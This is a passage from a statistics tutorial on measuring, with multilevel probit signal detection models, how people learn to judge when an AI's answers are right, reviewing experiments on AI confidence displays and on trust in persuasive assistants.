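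Fitting separate regressions to correct and incorrect outputs would give the slopes of z(H) and z(F), but testing each slope against zero doesn't test whether d' changed. If the false alarm rate falls significantly and the hit rate doesn't change significantly, the cause could be a stricter threshold that also lowered the hit rate, but by too little to detect. The test of b3 compares the two slopes directly. In *Learning to Trust*, an experiment on learning when an AI is right, Li and Steyvers (2026) report slopes for the hit rate, the false alarm rate and d'.

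The coding of X also matters here. If X is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones, b3 stays at 0.015, but the coefficient of t becomes the slope of z(F), which is −0.0125. Anyone who read that coefficient as the change in −c would overestimate the shift toward strictness by a factor of 2.5.

The test of b3 also assumes that the evidence for correct outputs varies as much as the evidence for incorrect ones. If the evidence for correct outputs varies more, so that the slope of the z-ROC is 0.8, then a change in threshold alone that lowers z(F) by 0.75 will raise d' by 0.15. Over 60 trials, this produces a b3 of 0.0025 without any learning.

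### The model in R

In R's formula notation, with a column `accept` that is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the full model is

```
accept ~ X * t + (X * t | participant) + (1 | item)
```

R expands `X * t` into X, t and their product, and adds the intercept automatically. The `participant` term lets all four coefficients vary by person, so people can differ in their starting d', starting threshold, how fast they learn and how their threshold drifts. The `item` term gives each output its own intercept. X must be numeric here, coded ½ and −½.

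The probit scale is set in the `family` argument, not in the formula. In lme4 the argument is `family = binomial(link = "probit")`, and in brms, which fits Bayesian models, it is `family = bernoulli(link = "probit")`. Without the `link` setting, both packages fit a logistic regression. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a step-by-step tutorial that starts from the ordinary formulas for d' and c.

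A model in which everyone learns at the same rate will overstate the certainty of b3, just as a model without output terms overstates the certainty of d'. Suppose 40 people each judge 60 outputs, half of them correct, and people's learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.015. The 95% interval for the change in d' over the session is then approximately ±0.45, but without individual learning rates it would appear to be ±0.36. Including these rates gives each person four coefficients, so the software must estimate four standard deviations and six correlations, and with few participants the calculation may fail. Dropping the correlations, or using a Bayesian model with mild assumptions about the standard deviations, is a better way to simplify the model than leaving out the individual learning rates.

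People differ a lot in how much they learn. In one condition of the experiment by Li and Steyvers, 44% of participants counted as non-learners. When some people learn and others don't, the average b3 may not match anyone's learning rate, and a normal curve describes the variation in learning rates poorly. But it is hard to tell learners from non-learners by b3 alone. With 60 judgements from one person, the interval for that person's change in d' over the session is about ±2.3, so someone who learned nothing can easily appear to have improved by a full unit.

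### Why a rise in accuracy doesn't answer the same question

A simpler analysis marks each judgement as right or wrong and regresses that on trial number. This works if c stays at zero throughout, because percent correct is then Φ(d'/2), and accuracy on the probit scale rises by b3/2 per trial. If c changes, accuracy can rise or fall even when d' stays the same.

| What changes between the first and last trial | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
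|---|---|---|
| c rises from −1 to 0, d' stays at 1.5 | 68% to 77% | 90% to 77% |
| d' rises from 1 to 1.5, c falls from 0 to −0.93 | 69% to 69% | 69% to 90% |
| d' rises from 1 to 1.5, c stays at 0 | 69% to 77% | 69% to 77% |

In the top row, people become more cautious but no better at telling which answers are wrong. Whether this looks like progress or decline depends on how often the AI is right. In the middle row, people do get better at telling which answers are wrong, but they also come to trust the AI more, which completely hides the improvement in a balanced study. With the more accurate AI, the same increase in trust makes the improvement look far larger than in the bottom row, where d' rises by the same amount.

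Adding X and its product with t to a regression on accuracy would recover the information about bias. The result would be the signal detection model with different labels, and it is simpler to predict acceptance directly.

### A typical person's slope and the slope of the averages

The coefficients of a multilevel model describe someone in the middle of the group, whose person-specific terms are all zero. The group's average hit and false alarm rates are different, and usually change more slowly than that person's.

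Stata Press illustrates the difference with a clinical trial of two drugs for toenail infection, in which 294 patients had up to seven check-ups. The outcome was moderate or severe separation of the nail from the nail bed. With one of the drugs, the odds of this fell by 32% a month in a multilevel logistic regression, but by only 16% a month in an ordinary regression on the same data. Both figures are right. A given patient's odds fell by about a third each month, but patients started from very different points, so their probability curves were steepest at different times. Averaging those curves gives a shallower one.

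On the probit scale, the d' implied by the group's average rates is the typical person's d' divided by √(1 + V), where V is the variance between people on the z scale. This is the same formula as for pooled judgements. Suppose that, in the example with a b3 of 0.015, people's thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.75 and their learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.015.

| Outputs already judged | d' of a typical person | d' from the group's average rates |
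|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

The typical person's d' rises by 0.90, but the d' calculated from the average rates rises by only 0.65, with 0.35 of that in the first half and 0.30 in the second. This slight slowing occurs because the gap between fast and slow learners widens during the session, which increases V. Someone who looked only at the group averages might think that people were starting to reach their limit.

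The typical person's slope is the right one to report for a claim about how people learn. A hospital that wants to know how many AI errors its staff as a whole will accept after a month needs averages across people. A researcher can get these from the multilevel model by calculating each participant's acceptance rate and averaging the results, but can't recover the typical person's slope from an analysis of pooled data.

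The multilevel model also handles dropout better. If people who struggle quit after 20 trials, the average rates on later trials include only those who stayed, so the group will seem to improve even if no individual does. In the toenail trial, 70 of the 294 patients missed at least one visit. Stata Press explains that a correctly specified multilevel model can use incomplete records like these without bias if the missing responses are "missing at random", meaning roughly that the recorded data account for who is missing. That condition fails if people quit for reasons that don't show in their earlier judgements.

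### Straight lines and plateaus

A straight line implies that d' keeps rising at the same rate as long as people keep judging. With a b3 of 0.015, someone would have a d' of 3.6 after 200 outputs and 15.6 after 1,000. Learning is often fast at first and then levels off, and in that case b3 depends on when the experiment stops.

Suppose d' starts at 0.6 and approaches a ceiling of 1.5, covering most of the distance within the first 20 trials:

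d' = 0.6 + 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

Fitting a straight line to this curve gives a b3 of about 0.037 if the experiment has 20 trials, 0.010 if it has 60 and 0.003 if it has 120. A reader who compared these slopes would conclude that participants in the shortest study learned about twelve times as fast as those in the longest, although the people and the learning are identical in all three. The fitted starting point is also wrong. In the 60-trial experiment, d' on the first trial is estimated at 1.05 instead of 0.6, which could lead a researcher to think that people arrived with a fair idea of the AI's weaknesses.

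The simplest safeguard is to divide the trials into blocks of ten or so, plot the hit and false alarm rates for each block, and see whether the changes slow down. If they do, replacing t with the logarithm of t + 1 allows for fast early learning without adding another coefficient. Treating the block as a category, with its own d' and c, makes no assumption about the shape of the change but needs more data. A curve with a squared term can fit a plateau within the experiment but eventually turns downward, so it is a poor basis for predicting later performance.

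A straight line can also miss a change. If people improve for 30 trials and then tire and get worse, b3 may be close to zero. A b3 near zero is therefore evidence of no overall trend in d', but only comparing d' across blocks can show whether it was stable.

### Where to put zero

In a model with t and X·t, b1 is d' and b0 is −c when t = 0. If t counts the outputs already judged, t = 0 is the first trial. *Centring* means subtracting the middle value, here 30, from every t, so that b1 and b0 give d' and −c halfway through the session. In the example with a b3 of 0.015, centring changes b1 to 1.05 and b0 to 0.15, while b2 and b3 stay the same.

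Centring t changes what a test of b1 means. Before centring, a b1 that doesn't differ from zero suggests only that people couldn't discriminate at the start, and they may have done very well later. Centring also affects comparisons between conditions. If explanations help people learn faster but make no difference on the first trial, the difference in d' between people with and without explanations will be zero when t starts at zero and positive when t is centred. Both results are correct, but a paper that reports "no effect of explanations on d'" should say that it means the first trial.

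The estimated spread between people also depends on where t = 0 is placed. If people start out alike but learn at different rates, the estimated standard deviation of d' will be near zero when t = 0 is the start of the session and larger when it is the midpoint. Dividing t by the length of the session often helps as well. b3 is then the change in d' from beginning to end, 0.90 in the example, which is easier to interpret than 0.015 per trial and easier for the software to estimate.

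If some participants skip trials or stop halfway, subtracting each person's own average trial number can put zero at a different point in the session for them than for everyone else. Subtracting the same number for everyone avoids this.

### When later outputs are easier

If everyone judges the outputs in the same order, a rise in d' may come from differences between the outputs rather than changes in the people judging them. If the errors happen to be more obvious toward the end, b3 will be positive even if nobody learns anything.

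This can happen by chance even in a careful design. Suppose 60 outputs are shown in a fixed order and vary in how convincing they look as much as the statements in the tutorial do, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Chance differences in which outputs come early or late would then give the change in d' over the session a 95% range of about ±1.0. A true change of 0.90, as in the example, would fall within that range. Adding participants doesn't narrow the range, because they all see the same easy errors at the end. An intercept for each output widens the interval for b3 to reflect this uncertainty but can't remove the uncertainty, because each output appears at only one point in the sequence.

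Shuffling the outputs separately for each participant solves the problem. A given error then comes early for some people and late for others, so its effect on the trend averages out as the number of participants grows. With 40 participants, the range due to luck falls from ±1.0 to about ±0.16. If the outputs must stay in order, for instance because each builds on the last, it would help to give half the participants a different output in each position.

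Researchers can't shuffle the order of questions in records of everyday use. People who come to trust a chatbot may start asking it harder questions, where its mistakes are more difficult to spot, so their d' could fall even though they have become better judges. The company may also update the chatbot, which changes how often it is wrong and what its errors look like.

Even with shuffled outputs, a positive b3 shows that people improved but not what they learned. They may have learned where this AI tends to go wrong, got used to the task, or picked up some of the subject matter. An experiment that told only one of two groups after each trial whether the output was correct would show how much of the improvement depends on feedback. Researchers can test whether b3 differs between the groups by adding a predictor for group and its products with X, t and X·t.

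## An experiment on learning when an AI is right

Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn when an AI is right, using a task in which nobody could work out the answer alone. Each of their 200 online participants watched 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The participant judged the AI "Correct" or "Wrong", found out at once whether that judgement was right, and earned one cent if it was. The session took about nine minutes.

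Every animation actually had equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful cue. Any d' above zero therefore had to come from how people used that confidence. In the image experiment by Peters and Scharlau, by contrast, people's own knowledge of the images was enough to give a d' of 0.86.

Half of the AI's answers counted as right, so that a participant who always gave the same response would score 50%. Few people would choose to use an AI that is wrong this often. The confidence on each trial was a random draw, so the AI's errors didn't become easier to spot as the session went on.

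### Four ways of stating confidence

Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. Li and Steyvers generated the AI's confidence on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, 12% is −2, 27% is −1, 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. In every version, they drew confidence from one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. Both had a standard deviation of 0.5, and their means were 2 units apart.

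| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept at 80% or more |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept at 30% or more |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% |

The equal-variance model assumes two normal curves of equal width, and here the experimenters chose the curves instead of inferring them. An ideal observer, who knows the curves and always applies the best rule, has a d' of 2/0.5 = 4, which corresponds to 97.7% correct. Rounding the confidence to the nearest 10% lowers this slightly in the standard and reversed versions, because a displayed 50% gives no information either way. Li and Steyvers put the ideal score at 97%.

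Even the standard AI was poorly calibrated, because the curves hardly overlap. When it stated 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time. Participants who took its stated confidence literally would have underestimated its accuracy when that confidence was above 50% and overestimated it when it was below.

### The first ten trials and the last ten

Accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard AI, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident one, from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one and from 42% to 69% with the reversed one. The table gives the hit and false alarm rates behind three of these results, with d' and c calculated from them. (The early hit rate for the overconfident AI is inferred from accuracy and the false alarm rate.)

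| Version | Trials | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–10 | 72% | 48% | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| Standard | 41–50 | 90% | 18% | 2.20 | −0.18 |
| Overconfident | 1–10 | 72% | 62% | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| Overconfident | 41–50 | 92% | 19% | 2.28 | −0.26 |
| Reversed | 1–10 | 51% | 68% | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Reversed | 41–50 | 73% | 35% | 1.00 | −0.11 |

Li and Steyvers don't print the two rates for the underconfident AI, but people's accuracy in judging its answers sets a lower limit on d'. On a balanced set, 88% accuracy requires a d' of at least about 2.35.

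At the start of the reversed condition, d' was negative because people used a real cue in the wrong direction. They expected confident answers to be right, but in this condition those answers were usually wrong. By the end the group's d' was positive, so on average people had come to treat confidence as a sign that an answer was wrong.

People mainly got better at telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. d' rose by 1.4 to 2.0 in the three conditions, while c rose by 0.08 to 0.18. The paper reports no statistical test of c. With about 50 people per condition, chance alone could shift c by nearly 0.2 between the two blocks, even if we treat every judgement as independent. However, all three changes in c were toward less readiness to accept the AI's outputs.

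People left much of the available information unused. A d' of 2.20 is 55% of the available 4, and at the end people with the standard AI still made more than four times as many mistakes as the ideal observer. An unsteady threshold could account for this whole shortfall. If someone's threshold varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.76 on the log-odds scale, mostly between 32% and 68%, their d' would fall from 4 to 2.2. People may also have given some weight to their own impression of the dots, which could only add noise, and some were probably still learning.

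### Reading the slopes

Li and Steyvers also used multilevel probit regression to estimate the change per trial. They report the range of slopes across the four conditions, and every slope was significant.

| | Change per trial |
|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.018 to 0.027 |
| z(F) | −0.027 to −0.036 |
| d' | 0.045 to 0.062 |

The paper doesn't give the regression formula, so readers can't tell whether each participant had their own learning rate or how the regression coded right and wrong answers. The published slopes partly show how the answers were coded. The slope of d' should equal the slope of z(H) minus the slope of z(F). The smallest changes give 0.018 + 0.027 = 0.045, and the largest give 0.027 + 0.036 = 0.063, which matches the published 0.062 apart from rounding. Coding right and wrong answers as 1 and −1 would have halved the interaction coefficient, so the published slopes are in ordinary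 units of d'.

The same arithmetic gives a slope for c, which is minus half the sum of the slopes of z(H) and z(F). A d' slope of 0.045 is possible only if both rates changed as little as the ranges allow, so in that condition

slope of c = −½(0.018 − 0.027) = 0.0045 per trial

or about 0.22 over the session. The condition with the steepest d' slope gives almost the same figure. In the other two conditions c can't have fallen either, because the hit rate never rose faster on the z scale than the false alarm rate fell. This agrees with the small shift toward strictness in the rates, but without a standard error we can't tell how reliable it is.

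The regression slopes for d' are steeper than the group's average rates suggest. In the standard condition, d' calculated from those rates rose from 0.63 to 2.20 over the 40 trials between the middle of the first block and the middle of the last, a slope of about 0.039 per trial. The regression slope for the same condition is at least 0.045. The main reason is probably that the regression describes a typical person, whose rates change faster than the group's averages. Differences between people with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1.2 on the z scale would be enough to explain the gap. The shape of the learning curve may also contribute, because if most of the improvement came in the middle of the session, a line through all 50 trials would be steeper than one drawn between the first and last blocks.

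Neither slope can continue for long. If the group's d' kept rising by 0.039 per trial, it would pass 4 around trial 92, and no one can do better than the ideal observer.

The paper also gives slopes for accuracy, from 0.049 to 0.064, which look like the d' slopes but have different units. They come from a logistic regression on whether each judgement was right, so they measure changes in the log-odds of being right.

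### The learning model

The slopes show how fast people improved but not how they did it. For that, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which each person turns the AI's stated confidence into their own belief that the AI is right:

log-odds of belief = T + S × L

L is the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence. T is *baseline trust*, which sets the person's belief when the AI states 50% confidence, because L is then zero. S is *confidence sensitivity*, which is how strongly the person's belief follows the AI's confidence. A negative S means the person trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

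After each trial, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their belief, and both quantities move in proportion to the error:

new T = T + rate × (outcome − belief)

new S = S + rate × (outcome − belief) × L

This is a Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning from prediction errors that began in research on animal conditioning. T and S each have their own two learning rates, one for trials where the AI was right and one for trials where it was wrong.

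Suppose someone starts with T = 0.6 and S = 0.6, close to the estimated averages, and the overconfident AI states 90% confidence. L is 2.2, so the person thinks the AI has an 87% chance of being right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, the error is −0.87. With the rates estimated for that condition, T drops from 0.6 to 0.2, while S falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. If the AI turns out to be right, the error is 0.13, and T barely changes, but S rises to about 0.75.

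The starting values show that, before people had used this AI, they believed on average that it was about 65% likely to be right when it stated 50% confidence, and they expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Other evidence suggests that people act on this expectation. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that low-confidence and miscalibrated recommendations led people to reject even accurate advice.

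Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was higher after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29), while the rate for confidence sensitivity was much higher after right answers (0.55) than after wrong ones (0.05). The difference for confidence sensitivity may be due as much to the experiment's design as to the participants. When this AI was wrong, its confidence was usually close to 50%. L is zero at 50%, so S hardly changes on those trials whatever the learning rate, and they provide little information about it. With the underconfident AI, confidence was close to 50% when the answer was right, and the low learning rate for confidence sensitivity (0.04) was after right answers.

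### How trust and confidence sensitivity relate to c and d'

It is tempting to treat baseline trust as the criterion and confidence sensitivity as d', but each of the usual measures depends on more than one part of the model. In the model, a person whose belief is 80% accepts the answer 80% of the time. This randomness adds noise equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.7 on the log-odds scale. Let M be the midpoint between the average log-odds of the AI's confidence for right and wrong answers, which is 0 for the standard and reversed AIs, 1 for the overconfident AI and −1 for the underconfident one. Then, approximately,

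d' = 2S / √(1.7² + S²/4)

c = −(T + S × M) / √(1.7² + S²/4)

For the reversed AI, d' has the opposite sign. The table applies these formulas to the average T and S on the first and last trials. For the first three conditions, S is the midpoint of a narrow published range.

| Version | T | S | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 to 0.27 | 0.55 to 2.8 | 0.64 to 2.54 | −0.35 to −0.12 |
| Overconfident | 0.62 to −1.9 | 0.55 to 2.8 | 0.64 to 2.54 | −0.68 to −0.41 |
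| Underconfident | 0.57 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 2.8 | 0.64 to 2.54 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Reversed | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.59 to −1.2 | −0.68 to 1.33 | −0.35 to −0.25 |

Baseline trust (T) fell by 2.5 with the overconfident AI and rose by 1.9 with the underconfident one, yet the criterion (c) rose slightly in both cases. As people paid more attention to confidence, the overconfident AI's high confidence ratings would have made them accept far too many answers, but the fall in T mostly offset this. A neutral criterion would have required a T of −2.8, and people reached only −1.9, so they were still somewhat too ready to accept. People using the overconfident AI still accepted more than half of its answers, so it would be wrong to conclude from T alone that they had become deeply distrustful.

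The link between S and d' depends on assuming that people respond at random in proportion to their beliefs. If they instead accepted every answer they thought more likely right than wrong, any positive S would give a d' of 4, and T and S would affect only the criterion. The model has no separate term for how consistently people act on their beliefs, so the rise in S could partly reflect more consistent responses. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's decisions, but that doesn't show whether more consistent responses contributed to the rise in S.

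An experiment with a similar model shows that people can change how they use a probability scale without discriminating better. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after practice with an AI that was right 94% of the time. In this model, the slope relates people's stated probabilities to how often the cells were cancerous, and a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. Among people who saw the AI's original, cautious probabilities, the slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55 as their own probabilities became less extreme. The slope hardly changed in the groups that saw more certain probabilities or only yes-or-no predictions. All three groups became only 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate at classifying cells, with no evidence of a difference between them.

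### The people who did not reverse the scale

Li and Steyvers call participants non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. By the last trial of the reversed condition, confidence sensitivity averaged −2.15 among the learners and 0.01 among the non-learners, so the overall average of −1.2 is not typical of either group.

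The average accuracy of 69% is just as misleading. If the non-learners performed at chance, the learners must have averaged about 84%, nearly as high as people in the other conditions. A regression slope for d' would also hide this split. The split matters because extra practice might help a group where everyone is improving moderately, but people who never find the rule may need to be told what it is.

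The label "non-learner" is also slightly unfair. Both groups began with a positive S, so on average the non-learners had stopped believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, but hadn't adopted the opposite belief. Their d' would have risen from below zero to about zero, which would appear as improvement in a regression.

The 60% cut-off makes the size of the group uncertain. Someone who guessed on all 20 trials would have a 13% chance of scoring above 60% and counting as a learner. Someone with a true accuracy of 70% would have a 23% chance of counting as a non-learner. If the condition had around 50 people, the 95% interval around the 44% also extends about 14 points either way.

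In the model, the difference comes from learning rates. After a wrong answer from the AI, the learning rate for confidence sensitivity (S) was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. The two groups' rates for baseline trust were similar. The learning rates describe the difference more than they explain it, since people whose S changed a lot will have high estimated rates for S.

People who do reverse the scale may do so suddenly, when they notice the rule. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 people who each jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy at a different moment. Their average accuracy rose smoothly, although none of them improved gradually. Smith and Ell then took real experiments in which people learned to sort patterns by a simple rule, and aligned each person's results at the point where they reached 83% correct and stayed there. Accuracy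 rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. This alignment can exaggerate a jump, but their simulations showed that it hardly did so here.

Smith and Ell also found that several influential models that learn gradually from errors couldn't reproduce such jumps. Li and Steyvers' model belongs to the same broad family, but a learning rate of 0.50 lets it change very fast. For a typical learner in the reversed condition, two typical errors by the AI would be enough to turn S negative. Plotting each learner's results around their own turning point would help show whether the change was abrupt, though 50 trials leave few blocks on either side.

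### What made learning easy

Participants had three advantages that everyday AI users usually lack. The first was that the AI's confidence nearly revealed whether its answer was right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the language models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers with a dₐ of only about 1. At a d' of 1, even an ideal observer judges just 69% of answers correctly when half are right and half are wrong. With such an AI, confident answers would often be wrong and hesitant ones often right, so people would need many more trials to learn the best threshold.

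Immediate feedback also helped. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a text came from a machine, not whether it was true. With feedback, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 0.053 per trial, similar to the accuracy slopes in the dot experiment. Without feedback, the slope was −0.012 and not significant. The two slopes differ by about four standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people updated their beliefs after an AI's recommendation but received no explicit feedback, and the group as a whole showed no sign of learning.

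Participants also had nothing to distract them from the AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people outside the laboratory can often check an answer independently. Such checks might raise d' directly and provide a kind of feedback, but they could also be a distraction. Finally, the experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would still remember what they had learned after a week or apply it to another AI.

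### Assistants that were always wrong

People seem to learn much less when an AI can argue for its answers and nobody tells them whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and could revise their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's initial answer.

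The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in that fifth conversation. Participants who were unsure of their answer were in two separate experiments, one with feedback after each conversation and one without. Those who were sure of a correct answer were in a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random.

| Participant's initial answer | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
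|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, it made no reliable difference whether the assistant had always been right or always been wrong. Nearly half of the participants who had talked to the always-wrong assistant gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

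In the dot experiment, the AI was right half the time throughout, and people learned which of its answers to accept, which raises d'. Jones and colleagues instead varied how often the assistant was right, so people mainly had the chance to learn whether to accept its answers at all, which changes the criterion, c. In the last conversation of their third experiment, the model always argued for a wrong answer, so that conversation gives a false alarm rate but no hit rate, and neither d' nor c can be calculated for it.

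The first experiment does allow d' and c to be calculated, because the model's last answer was right for about half of the participants. Participants switched to that answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d' of −0.21 and a c of −0.81. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. People who were unsure of their own answer were very ready to accept the model's, and showed no sign of being able to tell when it was right.

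Across all four experiments, people did tell correct arguments from incorrect ones when they were sure of their own answers. In the researchers' fitted model, when participants had been 90% confident in the opposite answer, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more successful arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they had been 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point. Confidence made people who were initially right much harder to persuade, but had less effect on people who were initially wrong.

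Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The dot experiment supports the claim that trust starts high, since people began with a negative c in all three conditions where it can be calculated. The claim that trust is then lost rather than gained is less certain. Among participants who were sure of a correct answer, 67% abandoned it after feedback had confirmed four right answers from the assistant, compared with 38% of those who had seen the same four right answers without feedback. That gap is about three standard errors, which suggests that confirmation increased trust. But feedback also showed these participants that they had been confidently wrong on two earlier questions, so they may have lost confidence in their own judgment instead.

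Some people noticed the errors but didn't change their behavior. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants rated on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave the always-wrong assistant an average rating of 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, yet adopted the two assistants' final answers equally often.

The two sets of results conflict less than they may seem to. Participants in the conversations had only four trials to learn from. After feedback, 61% still followed an assistant that was always wrong, which is close to the 62% false alarm rate in the first ten trials with the overconfident AI. The assistant was also instructed to be as persuasive as possible, and participants earned no money for being right. With more conversations and a reason to be accurate, people who received feedback might well have learned to reject nearly everything the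 assistant said.

It is harder to say how people without feedback would do over a longer period, because Jones and colleagues removed a clue that people often have, which is how often the assistant agrees with them. They chose the first four questions so that the participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. Every assistant, whether always right, always wrong or in between, agreed with two of the participant's answers and disagreed with the other two. Outside the experiment, an assistant that is usually wrong will keep contradicting someone who knows the subject well, and that person may come to distrust it without being told that it was wrong.
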